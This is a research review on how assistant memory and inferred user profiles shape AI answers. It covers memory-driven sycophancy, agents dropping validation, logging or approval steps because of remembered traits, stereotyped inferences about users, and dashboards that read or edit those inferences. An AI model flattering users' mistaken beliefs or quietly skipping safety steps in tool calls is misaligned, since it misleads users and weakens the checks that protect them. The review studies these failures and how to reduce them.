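For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues recruited 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks, because invented conversations may differ from real ones. Each student sent 90 queries on average. The researchers gave several models either a student's conversations or a memory profile made from them, and asked for advice on personal disputes. They used a method from an earlier study, which took its disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A judge model checked whether each answer acknowledged any fault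 by the user.

Memory profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. For Llama 4 Scout, the profile made no significant difference, but the full conversations increased agreement by 25%. Invented conversations unrelated to the student also increased agreement for some models, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the effect may therefore come from the presence of a long conversation rather than from information about the user.

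These studies suggest that memory usually makes assistants more agreeable, but the size of the effect ranges from negligible to very large depending on the model, the memory software and the type of question. The median of 97% comes from questions chosen to be hard, so it is not an estimate of the rate in everyday conversation.

### Memories that change an agent's actions

A user who gets a flattering answer still decides what to do, but agents also act. They make tool calls, which are instructions to other software, and choose the settings for those calls. Zhang and colleagues tested whether memories of a user's everyday character altered settings that affect safety, such as whether to validate a change first, keep a log, require someone's approval or allow the change to be undone.

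Suppose an agent remembers that a user hates waiting in queues. Months later, the user asks it to update a company's customer database, and it skips the validation step to save time. The memory is accurate, but the user may never learn that it influenced the update, because few people would connect a remark about queues with a skipped validation step.

In 105 test cases, the models chose badly altered settings an average of 39% of the time without memory and between 61% and 76% of the time with it. The paper's introduction gives a baseline of 5.1%, which doesn't match its table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate without memory, at 22.9%, but its rate with memory was between 77% and 91%. The 39% baseline shows that choosing safe settings was difficult in these cases even without memory, but it doesn't explain such a large increase when memory was added.

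An agent could reduce the risk by never using personal traits to make such decisions. A user who wants to skip validation can say so in the request, and a company can forbid skipping it even if the user asks.

### Whose judgment the tests measure

These tests use invented users, which makes them manageable but simpler than real life. In the study by Feng and colleagues, each preference appears in one passage, with little else to contradict or obscure it. PersistBench gives each user 4 to 16 memories, while a real user may accumulate hundreds. Most of the models tested are also at least a generation old.

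Language models also judge most of the answers in these tests. They agree well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an answer takes account of an allergy. In PrefEval, a manual check of 200 verdicts found an error rate of 5%. But models are poor at judging whether the user is better off with the personalized answer.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether 87 people preferred answers written with memories, using requests and memories from their own ChatGPT accounts. For each request, one of three models wrote two answers, one with nine retrieved memories and one without. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive.

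When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory 39% of the time and the one without it 42% of the time. The rest were ties. When the instructions encouraged the model to personalize as much as possible, the figures were 35% with memory and 49% without. Only cautious instructions led people to prefer the answer with memory slightly more often, at 43% to 41%. The test used pairs of answers selected because memory had made a substantial difference, so these percentages don't describe typical use.

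Model judges chose answers that used memory much more often than users did. On the pairs for which people had a strong preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and a widely available scoring model chose it 81% of the time when it could see the memories. A company that used such judges to improve its assistant could get higher scores for a more personal assistant that users like less.

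### Why one repair can cause the other failure

The most obvious way to prevent over-application is to show the model only memories that closely resemble the request. Software usually measures resemblance by converting each text to a list of numbers and calculating how similar the lists are. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0% to 60%, the use of unrelated memories fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But the share of cases in which the assistant missed a useful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the higher minimum reduced misuse mostly by keeping the assistant from using memories at all.

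Suppose that "likes music with a strong rhythm" has a similarity of 0.55 to a request for sleep audio, and "has a peanut allergy" has a similarity of 0.35 to a request for a Thai dinner. A minimum similarity of 0.6 blocks the unwanted music preference, but also the allergy. No single minimum blocks the music preference and keeps the allergy, because the music preference has the higher score. Similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether one should affect the other.

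*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* describes a less drastic alternative to removing memories. One language model files each memory under a heading such as health, finance or employment, and the assistant receives the sorted list instead of an unsorted one. The researchers tested this method on seven models with the PersistBench questions.

The best version, in which the sorting model could add its own headings, reduced the use of unrelated memories by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2%. It also reduced missed useful memories from 23.3% to 20.7%. A fixed set of 11 headings reduced the use of unrelated memories by only 5.7 points and increased missed useful memories to 24.4%. Sycophancy hardly changed, falling from 96.5% to about 95%. This makes sense because a mistaken belief about money is correctly filed under "finance", the heading that applies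 when the user asks about money.

Sorting memories under headings works best when a memory and a request clearly belong to the same part of life. An allergy belongs under "health", but it matters most when the user asks for a recipe, books a flight with a meal or plans a child's party. A model that learned to use only memories under the matching heading could leave out the allergy and give an unsafe answer. The averages show no sign of this, but they don't include a separate figure for allergies.

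Zhang and colleagues trained a small filter, MemGate, to score each memory against the request by more than similarity. For GPT-4o-mini with OpenClaw, the filter cut the use of unrelated memories from 27.0% to 3.5% and missed useful memories from 14.3% to 6.7%. A good enough filter can therefore reduce both failures at once. However, MemGate barely changed sycophancy (33.5% to 31.5%), and badly altered tool settings remained more common than without memory (54.3% against 48.6%). GPT-4o-mini also helped create the filter's training examples and judged these results, which may have biased them in the filter's favor.

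### Reasoning about what the user meant

Another approach uses the Bayesian arithmetic from the start of the report. Suppose that, from memory alone, there is an 80% chance that a user wants strong rhythms and a 20% chance that they want something calm. Someone who wanted strong rhythms would ask for "something to help me sleep" perhaps 2% of the time, and someone who wanted calm sounds perhaps 60% of the time. Multiplying and rescaling gives only a 12% chance that the user wants strong rhythms, so the wording of the request outweighs the memory.

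*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* proposes RP-Reasoner, a method based on this idea. A language model considers several ways of using a memory, such as ignoring it, letting it support the answer or letting it dominate. It ranks these options by how naturally each would lead to the user's wording and, separately, by how plausible each is given the memory. It then adds the two ranks and picks the option with the lowest total.

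With ranks, the model doesn't have to estimate probabilities, but the method loses information about how strong each piece of evidence is. In the sleep example, the ranking based on the wording puts "ignore" first and "dominate" last, and the ranking based on the memory might be the reverse. All three options then total four, so the method chooses one at random, even though the wording is far stronger evidence.

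RP-Reasoner still outperformed the alternatives. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, it raised the share of cases in which the assistant judged every memory correctly from 48% to 73%. Simply telling the model to judge which memories applied lowered the share to 13%. A reminder helped models follow forgotten preferences in PrefEval, but reminders can evidently do harm when most of the memories are irrelevant, perhaps because they draw more attention to those memories.

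### Learning from people's choices

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used its participants' choices to build one that takes memory into account. A language model compared each pair of answers on 12 features, such as whether the memories were relevant and whether an answer assumed too much about the user. A statistical model then learned how much weight to give each feature.

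The reward model predicted the preferred answer 72.8% of the time for people it had not learned from. The best general-purpose judge was right 59.6% of the time, and always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55% of the time. There may be little room for improvement, because participants who repeated the task three days later chose the same side only 74% of the time, even when their first preference had been strong.

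The data set was small, with 291 pairs, and the two features with the most weight had nothing to do with memory. People tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more headings. An assistant trained on this model might therefore learn to write longer answers as well as to use memory more carefully. The researchers have not yet trained an assistant with it.

The answer people prefer is also not always safe. Participants said which answer they would rather receive, but nobody checked which was more accurate. A user with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that agrees with it, so training on these choices could reduce irrelevant personal remarks but increase sycophancy.

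### Different memories need different thresholds

By Elkan's rule, if overlooking a food allergy is 1,000 times as bad as mentioning it needlessly, the assistant should take the allergy into account whenever there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it matters. A taste in music needs a far higher threshold, because overlooking it does little harm. The assistant should give a user's belief about the Great Wall no weight as evidence about the wall, however closely the belief matches the question.

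An assistant could check a short list of the user's allergies, medicines and serious conditions before every answer about food, drugs or exercise, instead of relying on a similarity search to find them. It wouldn't have to mention them unless they changed the answer. This would avoid the retrieval failures that Feng and colleagues found, but not the cases in which the model ignored a plain statement. To catch those, a separate program could check each finished recipe against the list and block any that conflict with it before the user sees them.

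## Showing users what a model assumes about them

A language model estimates what its user is like from the conversation, even if it saves nothing to memory, whereas a program that checks an assistant's recipes against a list of allergies can use only what is on the list. The model's estimate is part of its activations, which memory pages don't display, and it can affect any answer until the conversation ends.

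A model's estimate of a user can contradict what the user has said. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations in which simulated users asked three open-weight models (models whose activations anyone can inspect) about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some users began by stating their age, gender, race or economic status. In one example, a simulated user said he was male and then asked about clothing design and other stereotypically female hobbies, and the model assumed he was a woman. Stereotypes led all three models to make this kind of mistake about gender.

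### How TalkTuner reads and changes the estimate

TalkTuner, a prototype described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024), was an early demonstration that people could see and change a chatbot's estimates of them during a conversation. It covers age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

TalkTuner reads each user attribute with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The researchers had language models write conversations while playing users of known types. They fed these conversations to Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is", replacing "age" with "gender" or another attribute as needed. The probe learned to predict the type of user from the activations at the end of that sentence.

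Suppose a model has two activation values instead of thousands, and they are 1 and 0.5 after a woman asks about a family holiday. The probe for "low income" multiplies them by weights of 1.2 and 1.6, adds the results and subtracts 1, which gives a score of 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*^−score), converts this to a probability of 0.73. The dashboard beside the chat shows "low income" at 73% and updates the figure as the conversation continues.

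The software can also use the weights to change the estimate. If the woman tells the dashboard that her income isn't low, the software can subtract 1.2 from the first value and 1.6 from the second, leaving −0.2 and −1.1. The score falls to −3 and the probability to 5%. The model then computes its answer from the altered values, so it might suggest hotels and a hire car instead of campsites and buses. TalkTuner works similarly, but uses one set of probes to read the estimate and another to change it.

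Either holiday plan might suit her, but unless she sees the estimate, she won't know that the model left anything out because of it. If she had asked how to treat a damaged tooth, the model could have left out the more expensive treatment because of the same estimate.

The probes identified the role-played users' attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy. In the user study, 19 people tried an ordinary chatbot, one with a read-only dashboard and one with a dashboard they could also control. Participants liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased behaviour, and the dashboard increased their sense of control. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, the TalkTuner research also found evidence that users the model assumed were men got longer and more detailed answers than those it assumed were women. The user study was small and its main findings are about participants' impressions,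 so it doesn't establish that correcting the dashboard got them better answers.

### Changing the estimate more reliably

A dashboard should show what the model has inferred about the user, even if that is wrong. But TalkTuner's probes learned from labels that described the role-played user, so a probe could correctly display "man" while the model wrote its answers for a woman.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained on the model's own guesses about the user instead. They gave a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's income was low, middle or high. They compressed the activations from the conversation into 128 numbers and added these to the activations of a copy that had not seen the conversation. They then adjusted the compression to make the copy's answers match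 the original's as closely as possible.

To change an estimate, the researchers shifted the 128 numbers toward those typical of another kind of user. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the model's answers about the attribute, compared with 21% for an equally large shift in the ordinary activations and 13% for a random shift. The advantage over shifting ordinary activations was smaller in the two other models, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

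These percentages come from questions about the user. The evidence for ordinary requests is a set of examples. In one, changing the inferred income from middle to low produced cheaper travel recommendations. In Llama, the edits also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes, so a woman who corrected her income could unknowingly change what the model assumed about her education or politics. A dashboard would need to show these side effects.

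The method also revealed the default user that the models assume before they have information about an individual. All three models assumed a European man with a middle income, no strong politics, a neutral mood and good intentions, but they were confident only about the good intentions. Holmov and colleagues suggest that the conversations they used probably shaped this default.

### Profiles that users can edit as text

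Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Judy Kay has argued for scrutable user models, which let people inspect, question and revise what a system assumes about them. Many recommenders store a user's tastes as unlabelled numbers, which are not scrutable in this sense.

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed that recommenders replace such numbers with a short written summary and personalize from that alone. A film recommender might hold the sentence "Likes slow crime dramas and beach films", which anyone can read and correct. Unlike TalkTuner, this approach shows users the actual text the recommender uses, so they don't have to trust a probe's interpretation of the model. The recommender may still not respond to the text as the user intends.

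*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) tested whether editing a profile to express a dislike changes the recommendations. For each of three features, the researchers took 200 users whose profiles mentioned it favourably, had a language model rewrite each profile to say that the user disliked it, and compared the top ten recommendations before and after. The feature appeared only slightly less often after the edit. The researchers planned to train the recommender on more examples of dislikes, which suggests that it had seen too few to learn how to respond to them. Someone who edits a profile to avoid diet videos or betting needs this kind of edit to work.

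A later reproduction, *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), examined the recommender's internal activations. Editing a user's text profile shifted the activations smoothly and in a consistent direction, but they grouped profiles more by wording than by users' tastes. The researchers labelled 1,500 users by the genre that dominated their reviews and trained a probe to predict that genre from the activations. The probe was right 44.9% of the time, whereas always guessing "romance" would have been right 53%. An edit can therefore change how the recommender represents a profile without making it match the user's taste any better.

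Software made the edits in the 2024 test, as it did in some other studies that Guo and colleagues list in their paper on Instagram's editable interests. A real user might write something harder to interpret, such as "no more beach films unless they're old".

### Does the probe show what drives the answer?

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses, and TalkTuner's accuracy figures don't rule this out. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) showed this by training a classifier only on the wording of the same conversations. The classifier was 92% to 98% accurate, and all of TalkTuner's reading probes scored within its margin of error. The role-played users had dropped so many hints that a program could identify them by their vocabulary.

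Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the available improvement it achieves:

(probe accuracy − accuracy from wording alone) / (1 − accuracy from wording alone).

If wording alone gives 95% accuracy and the probe gives 96%, the probe has achieved only one-fifth of the possible improvement. Garg concludes only that these accuracies can't show whether the model has an internal picture of its user.

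Experiments that change the activations are better evidence. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained hints of the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. Across five models, larger differences in activations often came with larger differences in recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. The correlation was weak when the hints barely changed the recommendations.

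The researchers then removed the part of the activations associated with race. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the share of films stereotypically linked to the user's race by 9 to 13 percentage points, while removing a random part made almost no difference. Removing the race-related part also worked better than a written instruction to ignore demographics, which sometimes backfired in another model. So this part of the activations influences the answer, but it may represent the topic more than the person. For example, a model could recommend a film about Kwanzaa because the user mentioned Kwanzaa.

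Removing one attribute's influence without disturbing another was harder. In 18 tests on conversations with two kinds of hint, the targeted stereotype fell significantly in seven, and the other stayed unchanged in only three of those. Yan and colleagues also point out that some adaptation protects users. If a chatbot has correctly inferred that its user is a child, a control that deletes the inference could remove age-appropriate recommendations along with the stereotypes. OpenAI's refusal to let ChatGPT users edit their predicted age category makes sense for this reason, though it inconveniences misclassified adults.

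Reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer would be simpler, but it doesn't reliably reveal the influence of the user's identity. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) gave Claude models 280 user identities on tasks where identity should have been irrelevant. When the user was identified as a well-known AI figure, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would in a dilemma, and the effects for some individuals were larger. Yet the models' reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. For Claude, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left some mentions out.

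Reading activations could reveal more, but the probe experiments described here used fairly small open-weight models. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can't attach a probe to the model, so they would depend on the company to build a dashboard and report the results honestly.

### How a display can mislead

TalkTuner's percentage, as in "Low income, 73%", is the probe's confidence in its classification. It is easy to misread as the chance that the user has a low income, or as the strength of the model's assumption. The percentage is well calibrated only if the probe's training conversations resembled the user's.

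Holmov and colleagues trained probes to detect user attributes, using messages in which users stated an attribute outright or gave a stereotyped hint. On similar messages, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.39 to 0.43 on conversations from a collection of about 27,000 ordinary chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards. Probes trained on conversations from that collection scored about 0.7. This comparison somewhat favours the second set of probes, because they had learned to predict the same kind of multiple-choice guesses that were used as the correct answers. The adversarial prompts are also unlike most people's chats. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that a dashboard showing users what these probes infer could do very well in laboratory tests and still be wrong for many users.

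People may not notice such errors. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites research in which explanations increased trust in an AI system even when they misrepresented how it worked. TalkTuner's users could therefore have felt more in control even if some of the bars were wrong.

Karny and colleagues' own trial is more encouraging. They randomly assigned 246 people to chat with no display, a fixed one or one that updated with every message. The displays used activations to show six traits of the chatbot, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. Participants predicted how the chatbot would behave and later judged how it had behaved. Both displays improved participants' accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation and reduced overconfidence, and the updating display did better than the fixed one.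 Karny and colleagues report that *Neural Transparency* (2025), which introduced the fixed display, found that users misjudge which traits their own instructions to a chatbot will bring out.

This trial tested predictions instead of only asking whether people liked the display, but it concerned the chatbot's traits. A display of the user's own attributes could work differently, because people know their own age, for example, and can recognise a wrong guess at once. But they can't tell whether the model is using that guess. A dashboard could reveal this by showing how the answer would change under a different setting.

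### Seeing a sensitive guess

Some estimates could upset the person they describe. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) examined this by having 18 regular ChatGPT users judge 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note and offers to send some work that night. The software infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

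Participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some disliked an inference because it was wrong or distorted. Others accepted that it was right but didn't want the system to have it or show it to anyone else. Correcting the inference would satisfy the first group, but the second needs a way to restrict its use. Even participants with strong privacy concerns were generally comfortable with the chatbot's company using inferences, but less so with advertisers and other companies' apps.

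The results probably understate the problem, because people who share their chat histories with researchers are likely to be less bothered by such guesses than most. A sample of 18 also can't represent everyone who confides in a chatbot. The inferences came from software the researchers built, so they show what a model could conclude, not what ChatGPT had assumed.

A dashboard could keep sensitive categories, such as health and mood, closed until the user opens them. Seeing "depressed, 80%" beside a chat window could make someone in distress feel worse, and the number may be wrong. Hiding every sensitive guess would spare people some discomfort, but the guesses could still affect the answers they get.

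### Who will maintain a profile

A dashboard helps only if people look at it. Many owners of Nest thermostats hadn't checked their schedules for over six months, although a schedule is far simpler than a profile and mistakes in it cost them money. A correction to a model's activations is even more work to maintain, because the user has to reapply it in each new conversation unless the software saves it.

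Supporters of editable profiles reply that people will make the effort to edit them if they see a benefit. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, cites earlier studies as evidence that edits which improve recommendations can encourage further feedback and raise satisfaction. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning, someone who deletes beach films from a profile and still gets nearly as many has little reason to edit it again.

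Users would have much less upkeep if an assistant raised an estimate only when it affected the answer. The assistant could draft the holiday plan twice, once for a low income and once for a middle one, and compare the drafts. Unless they were nearly the same, it could add "I've assumed a tight budget" and offer the alternative. For the damaged tooth, it should list both treatments with their prices, because a wrong guess would be too harmful and the user can choose without telling the assistant what she earns.
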